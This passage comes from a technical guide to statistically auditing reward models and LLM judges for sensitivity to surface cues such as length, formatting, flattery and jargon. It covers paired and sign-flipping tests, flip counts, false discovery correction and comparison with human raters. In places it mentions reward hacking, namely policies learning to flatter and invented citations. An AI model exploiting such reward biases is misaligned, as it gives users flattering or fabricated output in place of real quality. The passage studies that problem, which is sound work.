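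The conversion also assumes that the margins are on the right scale. With scores as close together as ArmoRM's, a margin of 0.03 would give 50.7%, and nearly every preference would look like a coin toss. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) corrects the scale by dividing each margin by a temperature T:

p = σ(margin / T)

For each model, the researchers choose the T that makes its probabilities best fit human preferences on about 11,000 pairs, then evaluate on different prompts. If T were 0.02, a margin of 0.03 would become 1.5 and the probability 82%. The tester can also report the shift in margin / T directly, which avoids the compression. However, a model that predicts human preferences poorly gets a large T, which makes its shifts look small even if a surface cue largely determines its rankings.

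Zang and colleagues compute a standardised effect size by dividing the average change in probability by the standard deviation of the changes. This measures how consistent an effect is across pairs rather than its size. An edit that lowers the probability by an average of 1 point, with a standard deviation of 1 point, has an effect size of 1.0. An edit that lowers it by an average of 10 points, with a standard deviation of 20, has an effect size of only 0.5, although its average drop is ten times as large.

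Reber and colleagues compare models with Cohen's d, a name used for several calculations that divide the mean score change by a standard deviation. Some use the standard deviation of the changes, while others use that of the scores. The choice can greatly affect the result because two versions of the same response usually get similar scores. If their scores have a correlation of 0.98 and the same standard deviation, the standard deviation of the changes is only a fifth as large, so dividing by it makes d five times larger. A report of d therefore needs to state which standard deviation was used.

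Zang and colleagues calculated effect sizes for 26 models on the chat part of RM-Bench, and their results also show why the sign matters. Putting responses into structured Markdown had an effect of 0.255 on Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a loss of confidence that they mark as statistically significant. The effect on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B was −0.489, a larger change in the opposite direction, but it is unmarked because they tested only for losses. A reader who checked only the significance marks would think the second model was insensitive to structure, although its confidence changed more consistently than the first model's.

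The best remedy depends on how developers will use the scores. If they will pick the best of several responses, it makes sense to compare the shift with the spread of scores among responses to the same prompt, since this shows whether the cue can change which response scores highest. If they will interpret the scores as probabilities, the temperature matters more. In either case, the tester should also publish the raw shifts so that others can rescale them.

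### Judges that compare two responses

The formulas so far assume that a model scores each response separately. A language model used as a judge often reads both responses and picks one, and its choice may depend on which comes first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges on 1,120 pairs of answers, presenting each pair in both orders. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on 44% and Llama3-8B-Instruct on 76%.

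Position bias may be less of a problem in newer judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found none in the 2026 language-model judges it tested, but found it in all of its typed decision models, which are cheaper judges that give a verdict without an explanation. Averaging the probabilities from both orders removes the bias but doubles the cost.

A perturbation test requires judgements in both orders before and after the edit, so each pair takes four judgements. Suppose a judge prefers the chosen response with a probability of 80% when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. After the edit, these probabilities fall to 60% and 30%. The average falls from 65% to 45%, crossing 50%, so the preference flips. A tester who always put the chosen response first would see only the fall from 80% to 60% and record no flip.

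Some judges give a grade instead of a probability. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) uses a five-point scale from +2, when the response in the first position is much better, to −2, when the one in the second position is. The verdict is then the sum of a preference q, which changes sign when the responses swap places, and a position bias b, which does not:

- chosen response first: v₁ = q + b
- chosen response second: v₂ = −q + b

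Solving for the two parts gives q = (v₁ − v₂) / 2 and b = (v₁ + v₂) / 2. The tester can use q as the margin and compare it before and after the edit.

This treats the steps between grades as equal, and it can fail at the ends of the scale. If q is 2 and b is 1, the first verdict should be 3, but the judge can give at most 2. The second verdict is −1, so the formulas give q = 1.5 and b = 0.5. An edit that lowered q from 2 to 1.5 might then go unnoticed.

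Zang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less suited to judges that give only a discrete verdict. For judges whose token probabilities are available, they score each response by the log probability of the verdict favoring it. The margin is log(P(A) / P(B)), which the tester can average over both orders and use in the earlier formulas.

A simpler rule is to call a tie whenever the two orders give different verdicts, but this discards information. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), the rule lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points on the adversarial items of the LLMBar benchmark because it replaced correct verdicts with ties. The number of ties also depended on the instructions. On another benchmark, a more detailed prompt reduced Claude's share of ties from 32.8% to 12.5%. A tester who uses this rule needs to count changes from a preference to a tie separately from full reversals.

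### What to report

The table lists the results to report for each cue and each direction of editing. For judges, the tester averages over both orders before computing these results.

| Result | Calculation | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Average signed shift | Average of (edited margin − original margin) | Which response was edited; the placebo's average |
| Average absolute shift | Average size of the shifts | The placebo's average |
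| Scaled shift, for comparing models | Average signed shift / standard deviation of original margins, or / T | The divisor and the pairs used to calculate it |
| Right-to-wrong flips | Number / pairs right before the edit | Rates and pair counts by size of original margin; the placebo's rates |
| Wrong-to-right flips | Number / pairs wrong before the edit | The same |
| Accuracy drop | (Right to wrong − wrong to right) / all pairs | Accuracy before the edit |
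| Skew rate | Share of pairs in which the version with more of the cue scores higher | The human skew rate on the same pairs |
| Coverage | Pairs with a valid edit / all pairs | Number of edits per pair |

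## Deciding whether a shift exceeds chance

Shifts vary from one response to the next, so their average is rarely exactly zero, even for an edit that has no consistent effect. Before interpreting an average shift, the tester needs to know how large it could get by chance.

### Why the versions belong in pairs

Suppose a tester edits the chosen response in 400 pairs, and the model's average probability of preferring the chosen response falls from 0.75 to 0.72. The probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.25 both before and after the edit, mostly because some comparisons are easier than others.

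If a tester treats the two versions as separate samples, the standard error (the typical error of the estimated fall) is √(0.25²/400 + 0.25²/400) = 0.0177. The fall of 0.03 is then 1.7 standard errors, which is weak evidence.

But both versions come from the same prompts, and an easy comparison before the edit is usually easy after it. Subtracting within each pair removes that shared variation. If the probabilities before and after have a correlation of 0.82, the standard deviation of the differences is

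√(0.25² + 0.25² − 2 × 0.82 × 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.15

The standard error is now 0.15/√400 = 0.0075, so the same fall is 4 standard errors. For the same reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using question-level differences to compare two language models.

### Flipping signs at random

Reward Auditor, the method of Zang and colleagues, builds a significance test on these differences. For each pair i, let Mᵢ be the probability of preferring the chosen response before the edit and M′ᵢ the probability after it. The test uses:

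- paired difference: dᵢ = Mᵢ − M′ᵢ, which is positive if the model lost confidence
- test statistic: t = average of d / (standard deviation of d / √N), where N is the number of pairs

If the edit has no effect, the labels "original" and "edited" are arbitrary, and swapping them in any pair only changes the sign of its difference. So the program gives every difference a random sign, recalculates t, and repeats this B times. If c of the random values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

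p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

Five pairs are few enough to check every arrangement. Suppose the differences are 0.10, 0.06, 0.04, 0.02 and −0.01, which add up to 0.21. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign the signs. Only two of them give a total of 0.21 or more: the real one, and the one in which all five are positive. The p-value is 2/32, or 0.06. (Changing signs leaves the squares of the differences alone, so ranking the arrangements by total or by t gives the same order.)

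The program samples arrangements because 400 pairs have far too many to list. Adding 1 to both counts includes the real arrangement. Without the added 1, p could be zero, and the test would be slightly too lenient. With 100 random arrangements and a 5% threshold, using c/B as p would give a false positive in 5.9% of tests where there is no effect.

The sign-flipping test assumes that, without an effect, positive and negative differences of the same size are equally likely. It does not require the differences to be normally distributed, and Zang and colleagues found that theirs often were not. For one edit, they report that the p-values from a rank-based test had a correlation of −0.02 with those from an ordinary paired t-test and 0.97 with those from sign-flipping. Skewed data alone probably does not explain this gap, because with hundreds of pairs, a t-test and a sign-flipping test on the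 same statistic usually give nearly the same answer.

### Significant and large enough to matter

A p-value mixes the size of an effect with the number of pairs. Zang and colleagues therefore also report the standardised effect size from the previous section, written here as e. In the example:

- e = 0.03 / 0.15 = 0.2
- t = e × √N = 0.2 × 20 = 4

With 9,999 random arrangements, the p-value would usually be 0.0001, the smallest value possible with that many. The fall is clearly not due to chance, but it may still be small in practice, since the model's average confidence fell only from 75% to 72%. With 40,000 pairs, a fall of 0.003 would also give a t of 4.

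Zang and colleagues declare a fault only if p is below the significance level and the effect size is above a margin m that the user sets in advance. The rule is sensible, but they use m inconsistently. In their definition of a suitable model, m is the tolerable fall in average probability, while in their decision rule it is a threshold for the standardised effect size. With m = 0.05, the model in the example is suitable under the definition, because its average probability falls by only 0.03, but faulty under the rule, because its effect size is 0.2. A tester should state the margin in one unit and use that unit throughout.

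In the experiment that links audit results to later training, the researchers set the margin m to the largest effect size among the models without a significant fall. Any model above that margin therefore has a significant fall, which makes the separate significance condition redundant. The margin would also tend to shrink with more data, as smaller effects became significant.

### Ten edits and 26 models

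The audit covers 21 models that score each response, three language models used as judges, and two models whose scores come from direct preference optimisation, a way of training a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. Five of the edits imitate untidy prompts and five restyle responses. For the chat prompts of RM-Bench, the marks in the paper's results give these counts:

| Edit | Applied to | Models with a significant fall | Largest effect size |
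|---|---|---|---|
| Added quotation marks | Prompt | 2 | 0.313 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | Prompt | 3 | 0.247 |
| Random username | Prompt | 12 | 0.509 |
| Random web link | Prompt | 13 | 0.530 |
| Typing errors | Prompt | 11 | 0.391 |
| Longer, more detailed version | Response | 4 | 0.774 |
| Markdown structure | Response | 9 | 0.906 |
| Synonyms | Response | 20 | 0.449 |
| Translation | Response | 22 | 0.741 |
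| Translation with Markdown structure | Response | 11 | 0.696 |

Zang and colleagues write that 21 of the 26 models failed under both prompt and response edits. In their results, 15 models did, and 22 had a significant fall under at least one edit.

The most common failures involve synonyms and translation, and they are better evidence of fragility than of shortcuts. The two surface cues are length, which significantly lowered confidence in only four models, and Markdown, which did so in only nine. The test cannot detect gains in confidence, such as the one that Markdown gave Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Detecting shortcuts requires a two-sided test, because reliance on a cue can also raise confidence. The formulas also apply the edit to both responses, so any bonus that Markdown adds equally to both would cancel.

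Significant falls were much rarer in mathematics and code than in chat. Of the 260 combinations of model and edit, 107 showed a significant fall in chat, 28 in mathematics and 16 in code. Neither length nor Markdown produced any in the two technical subjects.

Some of the falls may be justified. In the paper's example of a longer response, the original correctly gives the 23rd as a Tuesday when the first of the month is a Monday, but the longer version gives Wednesday. In the synonym example, the edited version corrects the original's description of a Danish pork dish as "roast beef". A significance test can't catch such errors, because a change in content can shift the score beyond chance just as a change in style can.

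### A test for flips

Flips require a separate test because each pair either changes or does not. McNemar's test compares the number of pairs that went from right to wrong with the number that went from wrong to right, excluding unchanged pairs. If an edit had no effect on accuracy, a flip would be equally likely in either direction.

The invented test of 100 pairs in the previous section had 12 flips from right to wrong and 7 from wrong to right. Nineteen tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly 36% of the time, so the drop in accuracy from 80% to 75% could easily be luck.

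For larger counts there is a shortcut formula. If b pairs went from right to wrong and c from wrong to right:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With 1,000 pairs and the same proportions, b is 120 and c is 70, so χ² = 50²/190 = 13.2 and p is about 0.0003. The accuracy drop is still five points, but it is now hard to attribute to chance.

A significant result alone does not show that the cue caused the shift, because a placebo edit can also cause more flips from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

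### How many pairs are enough

Small tests estimate the skew rate imprecisely. If a model prefers the bulleted version in 60 of 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the skew rate runs from about 50% to 69%. The model might have almost no preference for bullets, or it might prefer them more than twice as often as prose. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many pairs. With the same 60% result, the interval is 55% to 65% for 400 pairs and 57% to 63% for 1,000 pairs.

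The tester can also work out the required number in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size e with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of pairs should be about

N = 7.84 / e²

An effect size of 0.2 requires 196 pairs, 0.1 requires 784, and 0.05 requires 3,136. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes this kind of power analysis. It cites earlier work which found that standard-sized test sets are too small to reliably detect many of the effects papers report as significant.

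### Edits and models that are not independent

All these calculations assume that the pairs are independent. Suppose the 400 differences in the worked example came from 100 responses with four edits each. A response that is sensitive to one edit is often sensitive to the others, so its four differences tend to be correlated. If that correlation is 0.6, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.6 = 2.8. The 400 differences are then equivalent to about 143 independent ones, and t drops from 4 to 2.4.

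One solution is to average the four differences for each response and test the 100 averages. The sign-flipping test can do the equivalent by flipping all the differences from one response together. *evalci* resamples whole clusters of related items for the same reason, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives formulas for standard errors that are both paired and clustered. Prompts about the same source text also form a cluster.

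Results from models tested on the same prompts are not independent either. When 20 of 26 models lose confidence after a synonym edit, the drops are not 20 separate confirmations, because one badly edited set of responses could have caused all 20 drops. The models may also be related. Six of the 26 in Reward Auditor's study carry the Skywork name, and three are GRM models based on Llama 3.

Testing two models on the same prompts helps in comparing them, as long as the analysis pairs the results by prompt. Suppose one model's average fall is 0.03 and the other's is 0.01, each with a standard error of 0.0075. The first fall is significant and the second isn't, but that alone doesn't show that the models differ. If the two averages are treated as independent, the difference of 0.02 has a standard error of 0.0106 and is 1.9 standard errors from zero. If the analysis pairs the results and the two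 models' falls have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, the standard error is 0.0075 and the difference is 2.7 standard errors from zero.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares more than two language models by fitting a single statistical model that separates the effect of each language model from the difficulty of each question. It applies this method to six language models on 1,497 shared questions and concludes that claims that one model outranks another need both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons.

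### Testing many cues

A tester who tries ten cues that have no effect, each at the 5% level, has a 40% chance of at least one false finding if the tests are independent. Across ten edits and 26 models, about 13 of the 260 tests would be significant by chance alone.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the average share of findings that are false. The tester sorts the L p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than α × k / L, where α is the chosen rate. The k smallest p-values then count as findings. Here is an invented audit of ten edits with α = 0.05:

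| Rank k | p-value | Edit applied to | Threshold | Below threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | Response | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | Response | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | Prompt | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.019 | Response | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.030 | Response | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.041 | Response | 0.030 | No |
| 7–10 | 0.13 to 0.80 | Prompt | 0.035 to 0.050 | No |

The largest rank that passes is 4, so there are four findings. They include the comparison with a p-value of 0.016, even though that value is above the threshold for its own rank. Without a correction, there would have been six findings. Holm's procedure, which limits the chance of even one false finding, would accept only the first two. *evalci* offers both corrections and applies them to every comparison. Correcting only for the reported comparisons would let through too many false findings.

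The standard procedure treats all edits alike. Zang and colleagues expected the share of real effects to differ between prompt and response edits, so they used a grouped version. It gives each test a weight w, the estimated probability that the edit has no effect, and sets the threshold at α × k / (L × w). The number of findings is the largest k for which at least k p-values are at or below their thresholds.

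Suppose the response edits get a weight of 0.5 and the prompt edits a weight of 1. At k = 6, the threshold is 0.06 for response edits and 0.03 for prompt edits, and six edits pass: all five response edits and one prompt edit. At k = 7, the thresholds are slightly higher, but still only six pass. The grouped version finds two more effects than the standard one, both in response edits.

The weights cannot exceed 1, so the grouped version is never stricter than the standard one. Zang and colleagues argue that it still controls the false discovery rate, but this depends on how the weights are estimated. A tester should fix the estimation method before seeing the p-values, because otherwise they could choose weights that favour the expected result.

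### Showing that a shift is small

A non-significant result does not show that the edit has no effect. Suppose a tester runs only 50 pairs and again finds an average fall of 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Then t is 1.4, which is not significant. The 95% interval runs from a gain of 0.01 to a fall of 0.07, so the test was too small to tell whether the edit has an effect.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester first decides on the largest average shift that would not matter, for example 0.05 in either direction. The test then starts from the assumption that the real shift is at least that large and looks for evidence against it. In practice, the tester computes a 90% confidence interval and checks whether all of it lies between −0.05 and +0.05. (An interval of 90% corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each limit.)

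| Pairs | Average fall | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Shown to be within ±0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.03 | 0.018 to 0.042 | Yes | Yes |
| 50 | 0.03 | −0.006 to 0.066 | No | No |
| 400 | 0.005 | −0.007 to 0.017 | No | Yes |
| 400 | 0.08 | 0.068 to 0.092 | Yes | No |

The shift in the original example (first row) is significantly different from zero and significantly smaller than the margin. Only the third row would support a claim that the model's average confidence hardly responds to the edit. In the last row, the whole interval lies above 0.05, which is stronger evidence of a fault than if only the estimate exceeded the margin.

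The choice of margin determines the conclusion, so the margin has to be set before seeing the data and based on how the scores will be used. With a margin of 0.02, the first row would fail the equivalence test. A smaller margin also requires more pairs. If the true shift is zero and the standard deviation is 0.15, an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence requires about 77 pairs for a margin of 0.05 and 482 for a margin of 0.02.

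In Reward Auditor, Zang and colleagues define a suitable model as one whose average confidence falls by no more than m, but their test can only find evidence of a fall. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 had no significant falls in chat, yet its effect sizes were 0.190 for longer responses and 0.192 for structured translations. Qwen3-8B had a significant fall with an effect size of only 0.109. The correction for multiple tests may explain why the smaller effect was significant and the larger ones were not. To show that the Skywork model is suitable, the researchers would need the upper end of the interval for its fall to be below m.

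## When a large shift is not a shortcut

A shift that exceeds both chance and the placebo shows that the score depends on the cue, but that dependence may be appropriate, because the cue may help the reader, as numbered steps do in a recipe. Tone can also carry information. If an answer is confident about the dose of a medicine but hesitant about its side effects, the reader can tell which claim to check.

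Evidence that a cue does not improve the response has to come from outside the reward model, either from readers or from an argument about how the cue could affect them.

### When the score should not change at all

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, state the strictest demand a tester can make. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to a property Z if

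f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

where X(z) is the text as it would have been with Z set to z and all else unchanged. If f is a reward model and Z is the format, the list and the paragraph must get the same score for every response.

To work out when this demand is reasonable, the researchers divide a text into three parts. One of their examples is a classifier that predicts how many readers will vote a product review helpful, where Z is the review's sentiment. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which really is more helpful. Here is the same division for the format of a recipe:

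| Part of the text | Example in a recipe |
|---|---|
| Format does not affect it | Ingredients and quantities |
| Format affects it, but it does not affect readers' judgement | The asterisks that produce the bullets |
| Format affects it, and it affects readers' judgement | How easily a cook finds the next step |

If the last part is empty, Veitch and colleagues call the association between format and preference purely spurious, and ignoring the format loses no useful information. Under further conditions, an invariant predictor is also the safest choice when the link between cue and label may change between datasets. In their product-review experiment, an ordinary classifier learned to use sentiment as a sign of helpfulness and did worse than chance after the researchers reversed the link. Classifiers trained towards invariance did better after the reversal but were somewhat less accurate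 on data like the training set.

If the last part is not empty, an invariant predictor has to discard it, even where it would be useful in every dataset. Suppose readers compare list and prose versions of 60 recipes and 40 condolence letters, and prefer the list for 80% of the recipes and the prose for 90% of the letters.

| Reward model | Agrees with readers on recipes | On letters | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
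| Ignores format and picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always prefers the list | 80% | 10% | 52% |
| Prefers lists for recipes and prose for letters | 80% | 90% | 84% |

Only the model that ignores format passes an invariance test, and it agrees with readers least. The model that always prefers the list is the only one using a shortcut, but a tester who used only recipes could not distinguish it from the model that adapts to the prompt.

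Real attempts to make models ignore length have had a similar drawback. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes experiments with two methods that weaken the link between length and reward. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to judge which dependencies are spurious in each application. Their definition narrows that judgement to whether the cue can affect the reader. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts this causal notion with a view on which any single feature that predicts the label is spurious. That view is too broad, because it counts bullets as spurious whenever annotators favour bulleted answers, even if the bullets make the answers better.

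### Cues that matter in combination

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate two kinds of feature that researchers often call spurious. They use two probabilities from the literature on causation:

- **Probability of necessity (PN):** among texts that have the feature and a given label, how often changing the feature would change the label.
- **Probability of sufficiency (PS):** among texts that lack both the feature and the label, how often adding the feature would produce the label.

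In a film review, the director's name has a low probability of both necessity and sufficiency, because replacing "Spielberg" does not change whether the review is positive. Joshi and colleagues call such features irrelevant, and a model should ignore them. The word "not" has a high probability of necessity, because deleting it often reverses a sentence's meaning, but a low probability of sufficiency, because its effect depends on the words around it. A model therefore needs "not" to classify reviews correctly.

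A tester can check an irrelevant feature by changing it and confirming that the output stays the same. This test doesn't work for a necessary feature, because changing it should often change the output. The model is at fault if it treats the feature as sufficient, for instance by classifying every review that contains "not" as negative.

Both probabilities have counterparts in a perturbation test. Suppose the label is "readers prefer this answer to its rival". In a hypothetical test, readers and the model both prefer 100 list answers to their rivals, and both prefer the rivals to another 100 answers written in prose. The tester then changes the format of each of these 200 answers.

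| Edit | Readers change their preference | Model changes its preference |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a winning list into prose | 20 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Turn a losing prose answer into a list | 5 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

The model behaves much like the readers when the tester removes the lists, but adding them makes it switch to the worse answer eight times as often as readers do. The second row is much stronger evidence of a shortcut, and a test that only removed lists would miss it.

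Confidence needs a test that varies the content as well as the tone. Here are two invented models, each scoring right and wrong answers in a hedged and a confident version:

| | Hedged | Confident | Effect of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C, right answers | 1.4 | 2.0 | +0.6 |
| Model C, wrong answers | 0.9 | 1.5 | +0.6 |
| Model D, right answers | 1.4 | 2.0 | +0.6 |
| Model D, wrong answers | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.6 |

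Models C and D reward confidence identically when the answer is right, but only Model C rewards it when the answer is wrong. Model D's behavior is roughly what a well-informed reader would want.

The problem with this design is that the wrong answers introduce new features. Joshi and colleagues demonstrate this with a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The cue is word overlap, and the test items are sentence pairs that share most of their words although the second does not follow from the first. The model RoBERTa-large was right on 56.2% of pairs from a purpose-built challenge set and 93.6% of similar pairs from its ordinary evaluation data. The challenge set also required grammatical knowledge that the training data rarely called for, so some of the errors on it may have had little to do with overlap.

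Similarly, Model D would look like Model C if the wrong answers contained errors that Model D could not detect. The tester should first check that each error lowers the score when the tone stays the same.

### Comparing the model with readers

The main comparison between reward models and readers comes from Bharadwaj and colleagues, who tested five cues with 100 prompts each. They used double rewrites to produce one version with more of the cue and one with less.

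The prompts for length, list structure and jargon were one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For flattery, the researchers generated prompts that express an opinion. The vagueness prompts were about language technology research. Three people judged each pair, with ties allowed. Paid online workers judged four of the cues, and the researchers judged vagueness themselves because it required expertise. Four open reward models then scored the same pairs.

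| Cue | Skew rate of the reward models | Skew rate of the human majority | Disagreement with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| List structure | 89.5% | About the same | 12.6% to 15% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Under 44% |
| Flattery | Slightly below the human rate | About 50% | 40.6% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Over 50% |
| Average of the five | | | 39.4% |

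(The paper gives two figures for structure. The limit for length follows from the average and the other four rows.)

The models' skew rates would mislead a tester who had no human votes to compare them with. People liked the lists about as often as the models did, so the models' 89.5% rate for list structure is little evidence of bias, even though it looks like the worst case. People chose the version with more jargon in only about a fifth of pairs, so the models' 47.5% rate does suggest a bias, even though it is close to an even split.

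A low disagreement rate on structure does not rule out a shortcut either. The human majority chose the list in roughly 89.5% of pairs, so a model that always chose the list, regardless of content, would disagree with the majority in only about 10.5%, the lowest rate in the table. Low disagreement therefore shows that rewarding lists suited these prompts, but not that the models would stop rewarding lists where they are unsuitable, such as in a condolence letter.

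For jargon, a model that picked the version with more jargon in a random 47.5% of pairs would disagree with the majority about 49% of the time:

0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 = 0.485

The real models disagreed in over 50% of pairs, so their choices matched people's no better than random picks would have.

The result for jargon also depends on the audience. The rewriter's instructions were to add terminology suited to "a technically proficient audience" and to remove it for non-experts. Online workers reading everyday questions are closer to the non-experts. A panel of cardiologists might well prefer "hemodynamic" to "blood flow", and the same model would then disagree less with the human raters.

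Vagueness is not a surface cue in the sense used so far, because the rewriter had instructions to touch on many aspects "without providing enough detail about them", which removes content. A reward model that prefers the vague version fails on a quality edit, and we don't need to argue about whether vagueness might help the reader to call it a failure.

The length edits sometimes changed the content as well. In the paper's example, a sentence on the benefits of exercise becomes longer partly by recommending at least 30 minutes of jogging or cycling a day. Comparing the model with human annotators helps here because both judged the same two texts. Any better advice in the longer version could raise both the model's and the annotators' preference for it, so it doesn't by itself explain the gap between 60.1% and 33.7%.

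The paper's printed instruction for removing structure is a copy of the one for removing flattery. This is probably a mistake in the appendix, since the strong preferences for lists suggest that the two versions of each response did differ in format.

Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the same pairs to three commercial language models acting as judges. The models chose the flattering version in about 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%. Judges can favour a feature more or less than people do. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 points more than people did, while Phi-4-mini favoured them by 2.0 points less.

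### How much of the disagreement is noise

Three votes give a poor estimate of what readers in general prefer. Suppose 60% of readers prefer version A. At least two of three randomly chosen readers will prefer it with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

so the majority picks version B in 35% of such pairs. A perfect model that always chose the version most readers prefer would still show 35% disagreement.

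| Readers who prefer version A | Majority of 3 picks B | Majority of 15 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35% | 21% |
| 70% | 22% | 5% |
| 80% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 3% | Almost never |

The human votes in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* were often close. The paper reports an agreement rate that counts a unanimous pair as 1 and a two-to-one pair as 2/3. If all three annotators tossed coins, a quarter of pairs would be unanimous and the rate would be 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 75%. The actual rates were 85.7% for vagueness, 80.7% for structure, 77.3% for jargon, 74.1% for flattery and 71.9% for length. The rates for flattery and length are no better than coin tosses (tie votes can push the rate slightly below 75%), so much of the 40.6% disagreement on flattery could be noise in the human votes. The vagueness result is the most trustworthy in this respect, although its annotators were the researchers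 who designed the test.

Skew rates are less affected because they average over many pairs. For length, the human skew rate of 33.7% is 30 of the 89 pairs left after the researchers removed ties and fully split votes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 44%, well below the models' 60.1%. This is fairly strong evidence that the reward models favored the longer version more often than people did, though it is much less clear which pairs they got wrong.

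Majority votes also exaggerate how strongly people feel. If each vote went to the list with a probability of 80%, the majority would choose the list in 90% of pairs. The Bradley–Terry formula makes it possible to work out how large a shift the individual votes would justify. If a share h of readers prefer the version with the cue, a reward model that matches them exactly should score it higher by

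ln(h / (1 − h))

A score shift of 0.41 is justified if 60% of readers prefer the feature, 0.85 if 70% do, 1.39 if 80% do and 2.20 if 90% do. Removing the bullets from the basil answer lowered its score by 1.0. The whole drop would be justified if 73% of readers preferred the bullets, but less than half of the drop would be justified if only 60% did. The calculation assumes that the model's scores are on the right scale, so the tester may need to divide the shift by a fitted temperature first.

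### When people reward the cue too

Matching annotators' preferences is enough only if those preferences are good. A reward model that gave flattery the same weight as annotators do would show no excess in the last calculation, but a policy trained on it could still learn to flatter.

By that standard, the four reward models in the study look harmless on flattery, because people chose the flattering version in about half the pairs and the models chose it slightly less often. The flattery was mild, though, since the instructions told the rewriter "not to be over the top". The experiment also cannot show whether people chose it out of a harmless liking for warmth or a weakness that a reward model should not copy. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study which found that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of human preference.

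A confident tone has a similar effect on people. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested answers generated with different degrees of assertiveness. Annotators preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also distorted their judgements about which answers contained errors. Overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy and consistency. Asking annotators to look for mistakes is not a complete remedy, because tone may affect which mistakes they find.

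Testing whether people's preference for a cue is a shortcut raises the same problem as testing a model's. *JudgmentBench* (2026) generated answers at several quality levels, and the better answer was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons. The researchers then created versions with the lengths reversed and collected 300 more judgements from 12 annotators. They concluded that this still could not separate a bias towards length from a preference for substance, because longer answers may contain more useful analysis and rewriting an answer to a target length may change its quality.

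For some cues, a better standard is how the response affects the reader. For recipe formatting, the tester could give each version to 50 cooks and count the missed steps. For confidence, the tester could have readers bet on whether each claim is true, which would show whether the tone made their beliefs more accurate. Such experiments are slow, but a few dozen prompts may be enough to show whether the votes favor the versions with better outcomes.

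### Quality edits as a second yardstick

Quality edits give the tester a yardstick that doesn't depend on whether readers ought to like a cue.

*Judging the Judges* uses two edits that change an answer's length. The first expands the answer, mostly with filler, and the second truncates it, so that the longer version is more complete. A judge that relies only on length should prefer the longer version in both tests, while one that relies only on quality should prefer it only in the second. Three judges, Pro, Llama and Flash, favoured the padded answer by 0.40, 0.44 and 0.24 on a scale where zero means no preference. They also preferred the complete answer in 88–100% of cases. Claude slightly favoured the unpadded answer (−0.12) and preferred the complete answer in 96% of cases. The truncation test alone could not have distinguished Claude from the others, because judges that prefer length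 and judges that prefer completeness would both choose the longer answer.

A suspected bias can also turn out to be a response to a real difference. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a simple preference model chose the output from a later training stage 64.71% of the time in a comparison meant as a placebo. This could have been a built-in bias, but the researchers examined pairs with equal numbers of citations and traced the preference to a real increase in citations at the later stage. This explains the preference but doesn't justify rewarding more citations, since a longer list is no improvement if some of the citations are invented.

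Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, use quality edits on a larger scale. Their 15 attributes include correctness, harmlessness, relevance and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in a response, then rewrites the response around them to make a chosen response worse or a rejected one better. The researchers count how often each attribute's edit reverses the model's preference.

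One result suggests that the method works. Of three small reward models, only one was trained on a dataset about harmless answers. On prompts from that dataset, it was most sensitive to edits that made the chosen response more harmful, less neutral, less evasive or more revealing of private information.

When a user asked about betting on dog fights, adding false information or rude language to a cautious reply also raised its score under that same model. Jiang and colleagues followed up by testing 110 cases in which GPT-4o had made a reply disrespectful, typically by changing "What do you mean?" to "What the hell do you mean?" The three small models scored the rude version higher in 51–75% of cases. Two 8-billion-parameter models from the RewardBench leaderboard did so in 30% and 15%.

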